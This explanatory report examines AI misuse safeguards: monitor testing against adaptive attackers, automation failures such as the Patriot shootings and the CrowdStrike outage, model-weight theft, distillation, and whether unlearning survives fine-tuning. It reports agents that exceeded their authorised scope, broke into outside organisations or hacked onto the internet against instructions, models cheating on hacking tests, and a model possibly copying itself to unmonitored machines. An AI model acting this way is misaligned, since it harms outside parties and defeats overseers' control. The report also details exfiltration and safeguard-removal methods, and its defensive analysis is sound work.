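The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication.

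A 1% miss rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The rule also ignores everything a tester knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including that knowledge, and warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a monitor's previous version missed five of 100 attacks, and its new version catches all 300 in a new test. If the versions are similar enough to pool the results, the estimated miss rate is five in 400, or 1.25%, which is above the limit from the new tests alone. A large redesign would justify giving the old results less weight.

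### When the attacker chooses the test

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule holds only if the tests are independent and the probability stays constant. An attacker who adapts violates both conditions.

A set of 300 test attacks may consist of ten techniques, each reworded 30 times. If a system that catches one wording of a technique always catches the others, the tester has in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests with no misses can only rule out miss rates above about 26% (the approximation 3/n, which gives 30%, is less accurate for so few tests).

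The probability that a monitor misses an attack doesn't stay constant, because attackers look for the attacks that work. A monitor might miss one unusual disguise every time and catch everything else. If that disguise makes up one in 1,000 of the attacks a tester might choose, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen tests won't include it. An attacker may learn from each refusal, and once he discovers the disguise, he will get through every time he uses it. He can also share it with others.

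Some monitors learn what is normal for each user. A patient insider can also evade these by changing his behaviour so gradually that the monitor learns to accept it. The column in Communications of the ACM lists this kind of counterproductive training among the difficulties of detecting misuse.

If a system misses no attacks in testing, that puts an upper limit on its miss rate only for attacks chosen in the same way as the tests. For attackers who adapt, a more useful measure is how long skilled people need to break the system, as in the red-teaming of AI safeguards. It also helps to repeat this exercise as attack methods improve.

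### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer analyzing satellite data reported that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later that it had launched several. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew on duty examined the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch.

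The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve more missiles. He also had reason to doubt a system that had formally entered service only nine months earlier. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for the flames of missiles.

Podvig concludes that the alarm Petrov received probably went up the whole chain of command automatically, and that senior officers would probably have recognised it as false without him. This differs from Petrov's later claim, relayed by the Arms Control Association, that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, and from popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Even if the officers had believed the alarm, the country's leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command at that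 stage, which would have made it technically possible to send a launch order but would not have launched anything. The procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Hardly any documents are available, so he relies largely on memoirs and interviews, and parts of the story remain uncertain. If he is right, the Soviet Union was safer because its procedure allowed an alarm to start preparations but not a retaliatory strike. Operators also knew that their systems were unreliable. When a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres, only one obeyed it.

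### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how the US Army came to trust the automatic mode too much after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about this in 1992.

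On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base after classifying it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that both crew members died. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the accident had several causes, including a failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that this equipment had appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working, and also names Patriot's classification criteria and the operators' training as factors.

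Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot. The standby procedure had added a human decision, but the officer who made it either did not know or did not remember that the order would let the launchers fire automatically.

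The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootings were a rate of about 0.005% per flight. But they made up 18% of these 11 engagements (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft). The operating procedure was largely automatic because its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, which did not come.

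An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that exercises had already shown the identification equipment to be unreliable, and recommended manual operation. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, and called for more operator control. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer at battalion headquarters for failing to stop the second shot. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blaming the last person who could have intervened is a poor way to assign responsibility for an automated system's mistakes.

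The shootings also weakened the coalition's defences, because the Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask for permission.

### The CrowdStrike update of 2024

CrowdStrike's software detects and blocks attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines new detection rules that referred to 21 pieces of information, while the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of the data and crashed the machine. The software did this damage by failing, without mistaking anyone for an attacker.

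CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's tests missed the fault. In every earlier test, and in the first updates sent to customers, the rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never needed to read it. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and more cases of the same kind would also have passed. The program that checked new rules before release was built on the mistaken assumption that the software supplied all 21 items.

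Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each machine unless they could automate it. It took ten days for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

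CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If it had stopped after sending the faulty rules to 1% of the machines that crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

### Is there time for a person to decide?

The case for letting a system block attacks on its own is strongest when an attack would succeed before anyone could review it. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 sometimes broke into a target within hours. Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control directly.

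Human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it appears because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. People are also bad at watching for rare events over long periods. A general asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and says that if the crew is inadequately trained, the system is in effect fully automatic.

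Reviewers of AI misuse would face similar conditions. The hypothetical service in the earlier base-rate example flagged about 5,000 exchanges a day, of which nine or ten were real attacks. Spending three minutes on each flagged exchange would take about 31 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would see a real attack about once every three days, and might start approving or dismissing flags by habit. After 2003, the Army began training operators on cases in which Patriot was wrong, and taught them how to question its classifications. A host could also mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue and measure how often they correct the system.

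The need for speed is a reason to stop an attack automatically, but a much weaker reason to punish or retaliate automatically, since those responses can usually wait until a person has reviewed what happened.

The access a defensive system needs is another reason for caution. CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so it can detect and stop malicious programs before they act. A fault there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, although some still depend on the kernel. An AI system that could lock accounts or alter software across a company could do similar damage, and so could anyone who took control of it.

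### Automatic blocks and human decisions

A reasonable compromise is to let the system act on its own when the host can reverse the step, and to require a person's approval when the host can't. The table applies this rule to several possible actions.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one answer | The user rephrases or looks elsewhere | The system |
| Pause an agent or account for an hour | Delayed work | The system, with human review within the hour |
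| Disconnect a hospital's server | Delayed treatment, even after reconnection | A person, or the system under conditions the hospital has agreed in advance |
| Delete data, report a user to the police or act on someone else's computer | May be permanent | A person |

The Soviet procedure followed a similar rule. The alarm could lead to preparations, but people had to decide whether to launch. The other two cases show where the rule needs refining.

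Firing a missile is irreversible, but requiring a person to approve every shot would leave troops exposed to ballistic missiles. Commanders can instead set narrow conditions for automatic fire in advance, such as a confirmed missile attack in an area closed to friendly aircraft. The F-18 shooting also shows that operators must know exactly which step is irreversible, since making the launchers ready seemed reversible to that officer.

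The CrowdStrike failure did so much damage because of its scale. Repairing one crashed computer was simple, but repairing millions by hand disrupted hospitals and airlines. The rule therefore needs to limit how many actions a system may take automatically before a person checks them. If a monitor that normally blocks 5,000 exchanges a day suddenly blocks 100,000 in an hour, either the host is under an enormous attack or the monitor is faulty. Switching the monitor off automatically at that point would be a mistake, because an attacker could disable it by triggering the limit on purpose. The host could instead let it keep withholding individual answers but stop it from suspending any more accounts until someone has found the cause.

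### Could an AI agent be the defender?

A capable agent could investigate alarms much faster than human staff and act on what it found. But in 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond their authorised scope and broke into outside organisations. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet and published test results against instructions.

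These incidents do not show how often a defensive agent would fail. The agents were being tested on their attack skills, and OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails from the models that breached Hugging Face. Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic's failures involved a handful of its 141,006 tests. But Anthropic meant to cut its models off from the internet in every test, so in most of them the model probably had no chance to attack anyone outside. The failure rate among tests with internet access could be far higher.

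In Anthropic's breaches, Claude attacked real organisations because it wrongly believed they were part of the test. A defensive agent tracing an intruder could similarly mistake another company's server for part of the network it was protecting.

Gallagher and colleagues also cite a study by the AI company Dreadnode, which found that leading models routinely cheat on tests of hacking ability and that instructions not to cheat do not reliably stop them. An agent's high score on a test of defence might therefore overstate its skill, and written instructions are not enough to keep it within its authority. The host should enforce the limits through permissions that the agent cannot change, such as passwords that work only on the host's own machines. It should also test those limits before relying on them, since Anthropic's isolation failed because of a set-up error.

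An agent could still do much of a defender's work within such limits. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, trustworthy AI could rank alerts, summarise complicated events and propose responses to human investigators. An agent could also quarantine a single machine on its own if staff could easily reconnect it. Current evidence does not justify giving an agent general authority over a network.

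### Who tests these systems now?

The UK's AI Security Institute, SecureBio and several private firms test developers' safeguards. Their published results are useful evidence of how well the safeguards block answers, but they don't show how often a company suspends the wrong account or how quickly it restores that account.

An outside test can also become outdated. Each new version of CrowdStrike's Windows software goes through a Microsoft certification programme with the detection rules current at the time. The test doesn't cover rules sent out later, such as those of July 2024. After the outage that month, CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code and processes. A host that regularly updates its monitor would need repeated outside tests, including of small updates.

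The law does little to fill these gaps. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company that made Anthropic's mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action. Transformer reports that California requires the largest AI developers to file regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally, but the state does not publish them or set a minimum standard for what they contain. From January 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. The auditors will not have to judge whether the plans are any good, so a company could pass with a plan that sets no limit on wrongful blocks.

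## How can a capable model leave its developer's control?

A model's weights leave its developer's control when the developer publishes them, when someone with permission to use them passes them on, or when someone steals them. A competitor without the weights can also reproduce part of what the model does through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
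|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The exact weights, usually with software to run them | Computers |
| Leak | The exact weights | Computers, and sometimes the software |
| Theft | The exact weights, perhaps before the model is on sale | Computers, and the model's architecture (the layout the weights fit into) if the thief did not take it too |
| Distillation | The model's answers to chosen questions | Another model to train, and computers to train and run it |

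### Releases and leaks

A release can give anyone a model close to the best in the world. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish the full weights on 27 July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that on several benchmarks K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, which fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. A hobbyist could store the model but not run it on a home computer.

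In a leak, a model spreads beyond the recipients its developer chose. In early 2023 Meta was sharing its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and by March someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. RAND (2024) counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

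The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model's weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 3% with 30 people and about 86% with 2,000. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it reduces the number of people who have access to somewhere in the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

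### What a thief gains

A thief avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to run it, which cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens by an estimate that RAND quotes. It is less clear that theft would be profitable. In the informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the computers to undercut OpenAI's prices, and that a thief could learn a model's architecture from its weights but little about how the developer trained it. Banerjee sees more value in using the model without its safeguards, or in stealing an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a model with its own goals might copy itself to unmonitored computers.

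### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND, the research organisation that evaluated Chicago's list, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how someone might steal weights. It identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover conventional break-ins: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten, less secure copy. Four more cover eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and pressure on people, such as bribery or extortion. The ninth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation.

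Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The attack on it began with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The employee's copy still had a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

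| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and the company's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
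| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Attackers can differ greatly in their chance of success. According to the summary RAND (2024) published with the report, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rough expert judgements about a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection.

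The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND offers the levels as guidelines, so a company that claims to have reached one has not passed an official test.

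### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

If the report is right, neither company has the protection that RAND considers necessary against routine operations by leading state hackers. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, so a company even slightly below it may be unable to stop a disgruntled employee who has access to the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

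A company could close that gap fairly soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors, and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. But RAND was similarly hopeful in May 2024, when it said that companies could take all of its most urgent measures within a year, including reducing the number of people with access and setting up programmes against insider threats. Few companies had adopted them at the time. If the newspaper's sources are right, the two companies had barely reached SL3 two and a half years later.

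By the end of 2023, Anthropic had issued its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. RAND describes such policies as commitments to match security to the risk a model presents, but found in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Outside inspection would be better evidence than a company's promise or an anonymous source. On the day of the newspaper's report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, including to assess their safety measures.

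Few losses of leading models' weights are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND adds that advanced intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

A thief also has good reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appears in public. The developer could not run that test on stolen weights that a state used only on its own computers. The public record would therefore consist mostly of leaks like LLaMA's even if secret thefts were more common.

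### Limits on outgoing data

The sheer size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief who steals them over a network has to send a great deal of data out. Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

size = 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

time at 100 megabits a second = 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

A thief could therefore finish over a weekend. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, the same transfer takes about 185 days, which gives security staff more time to notice it. At that rate, a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about 17 months.

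The limit barely slows a machine that sends out only text. A token takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabit a second is enough for about 31,000 tokens a second. But a large service sends out far more than that in total. If its customers received a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure), it would send out 4 terabytes of text a day, twice the size of the model in the example, so a limit on the company's whole internet connection could not be tight enough to protect the weights.

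The developer could instead limit how fast each machine that holds the weights can send data out. But a large service keeps copies of the weights on many machines, and a thief who controlled 1,000 of those machines could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in under five hours. The developer would therefore also have to watch for unusual traffic across all the machines combined.

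RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The limits probably suit research and storage systems best, since these do not have to serve millions of customers.

A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, transferring the file at 1 megabit a second takes 46 days instead of 185, although the copy will usually perform somewhat worse. RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware, because RAND does not rely on software to stop attackers at that level.

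Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or finding another copy on a less protected system. It also does not protect smaller secrets, such as a model's architecture, which RAND points out an engineer can memorize. A slow connection does little to prevent distillation, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes and would pass through the 1-megabit limit in about nine hours.

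### Why a distilled model is an imitation

A company that wants to distil a model sends it a large number of prompts and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to give the answers that the original, called the teacher, gave. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces this error:

error = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

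Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If p is close to 1 for every token in the teacher's answer, the error is close to zero, and the student would answer that prompt almost exactly as the teacher did.

The student still has different weights from the teacher, and it may have a different architecture and far fewer parameters. It may also answer quite differently when a prompt is unlike any in the collection. A distiller cannot collect answers that the teacher refuses to give or that a classifier blocks. Someone who steals the teacher's weights gets all of its abilities, including those its safeguards normally hold back, whereas a distiller gets only what appeared in the answers, and often only part of that.

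The teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student. The classifiers around the teacher stay with its developer, and the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its own developer trains it to.

Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

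### The American warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

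The companies allegedly hid the origin of their requests by using intermediaries known as "transfer stations", spread the requests over many accounts, and switched to another route when a host blocked one. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Insider reports Anthropic's estimate that the three had used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many genuine customers would exceed the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so the host has to connect the accounts, as it does when an attacker splits a harmful task among several.

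The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version of one of these models, but that would still fall outside the period the agencies give. The mistake is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

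The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a claim the White House had made in July. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This is some evidence for the claim, but K3 could also have learned to call itself Claude from Claude's answers that other people had posted online. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

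The timing also limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3's training. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of the US government's order, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Apart from the short time before the order, Moonshot would have had about two weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That might be enough for some late fine-tuning, but hardly for the initial training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used older models for longer, and the agencies list more than a dozen. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

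None of the six accused companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions after the warning, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the U.S. accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports its claim that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims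 of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry is right that Chinese companies are not the only ones that do this. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But the ministry's argument does not address the more specific accusation that the six companies hid their identities to get around the hosts' rules.

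The agencies want American companies to check customers' identities more carefully and to share what they learn about distillation campaigns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. The agencies also suggest that hosts quietly give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or switch these users to a weaker model.

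Secret changes of this kind could harm legitimate customers. A hospital's automated system may also run day and night, and if the host mistakes it for a distiller, the hospital will receive worse answers without knowing. If the host openly refuses a customer, the customer can complain or go elsewhere. Hosts could reduce this harm by checking a suspect's identity and confirming the abuse before lowering the quality of its answers.

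### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed models first do. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

This lag matters even if nobody steals the weights. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January. With a lag of four months, anyone could download a model with the same skill in May, so an attacker willing to wait would not need to steal the closed model or get past its monitor. Maintainers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw. If they needed all 90, users would have about a month to install the patch before an open-weight model could find the same flaw.

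The lag may be longer in practice than on tests. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar questions and worse on unfamiliar ones. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues in summer 2026 that he expected "a Chinese Mythos" by the end of the year or early in 2027. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview that spring, so his forecast implies a lag at or beyond the upper end of the institute's range.

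It is uncertain whether better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it shortens their development times considerably. If so, blocking it could give defenders more time. But the number of tokens a company collected does not show how much they improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those tokens. If K3's abilities come mainly from Moonshot's own engineering, blocking distillation would make little difference.

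The lag also affects how much a thief gains by stealing a model. As Banerjee points out, stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Based on the two measured lags, someone who stole a model on the day of its release would be four to seven months ahead of open-weight models. Someone who stole it earlier would also gain the months before release, so a developer has reason to guard a model most closely before announcing it.

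## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they survive?

A developer can make a dangerous ability harder to restore, but nobody has yet shown a safeguard that holds against someone who has the weights, suitable data and modest computing power. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing classifiers with a model, since they reduce accidental misuse and deter unskilled users. To stop skilled users who intend misuse, the developer has to change the weights themselves.

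### Refusals leave the knowledge in place

A model learns most of its core knowledge in the first stage of training, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Refusal training comes later and changes when the model uses an ability without removing the ability. A model that refuses to explain how a poison works may still hold the explanation in its weights.

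Further training can therefore bring the answers back without teaching the model anything new. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets sometimes weakens refusals too, so businesses can do this by accident.

### Unlearning hides more than it removes

Unlearning is an attempt to delete the knowledge itself. The developer changes the weights of a finished model until it does badly on a forbidden subject, while training it on other material to preserve its other abilities. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activations move towards a random pattern when it processes text on the forbidden subject.

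Researchers test durability by fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would, and counting how many examples, tokens or training steps it needs to regain the knowledge. Unlearning usually does badly on these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, and Tse and colleagues cite research that broke leading methods with as few as ten examples on unrelated subjects. If unrelated material restores the knowledge, it must still have been in the weights.

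Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use a tiny model to show how this can happen. The model has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into

output = a × b × x

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, and an attacker wants the output to equal x. Setting a to zero makes every output zero, whatever b is, so the ability appears to be gone. But a step of fine-tuning changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so the product ab starts to move towards its target at a speed proportional to a² + b². If both weights are zero, the speed is zero and this kind of training can never restore the ability. If a is 0 and b is 1, a single step of the right size restores it completely. Both models output zero for every input, so a developer who tests only their outputs cannot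 tell which one is safer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model. They used one set of facts about 20 authors to suppress the subject in advance, then fine-tuned the model on different facts about the same authors. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 0.032 for reproducing the new facts, but fine-tuning raised the score to 0.257. The model could also still learn the new facts after each of three other unlearning methods.

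### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer can also simulate tampering during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

harm(A(θ)) + λ × error(θ)

Here A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, harm measures its forbidden ability, and error measures how badly the original model does on ordinary tasks. λ sets how much weight the developer gives those tasks. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

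Results so far fall well short of safeguards that survive in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did not test a method called TAR because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate. Earlier researchers had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on forbidden subjects, and in some tests combined it with simulated attacks on the activations. The protection faded quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

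Li and colleagues simulate an attack by training a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material and noting which internal units change most. They then return to the original weights and push those units into a range where training barely affects them, much like the tiny model with both weights at zero. They report stronger resistance than older unlearning methods gave in several families of models. However, when they blocked updates to the selected units, a tenth of those in each layer, the model still learned about three-quarters as much as before, so it can also learn through other units.

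As with monitors, a defence that holds against one set of attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before a model is trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, first published their results in August 2025. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged documents that used at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A strict filter removed all the flagged documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones, such as advice to cover one's cough to avoid spreading pathogens.

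They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. On test questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance on biology related to weapons, and their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, over ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

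In a University of Oxford press release (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after attempts at further training. The paper is more cautious. It points out that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the text in the original training, is not much fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time, and they treat this as the price of undoing the filter. It is safer to read it as the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried, since they describe their models as still resistant after it.

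O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. The dataset they used for fine-tuning and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and both cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Collecting data on the dangerous knowledge itself would take expertise that many attackers lack.

In some fields the data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in the largest model.

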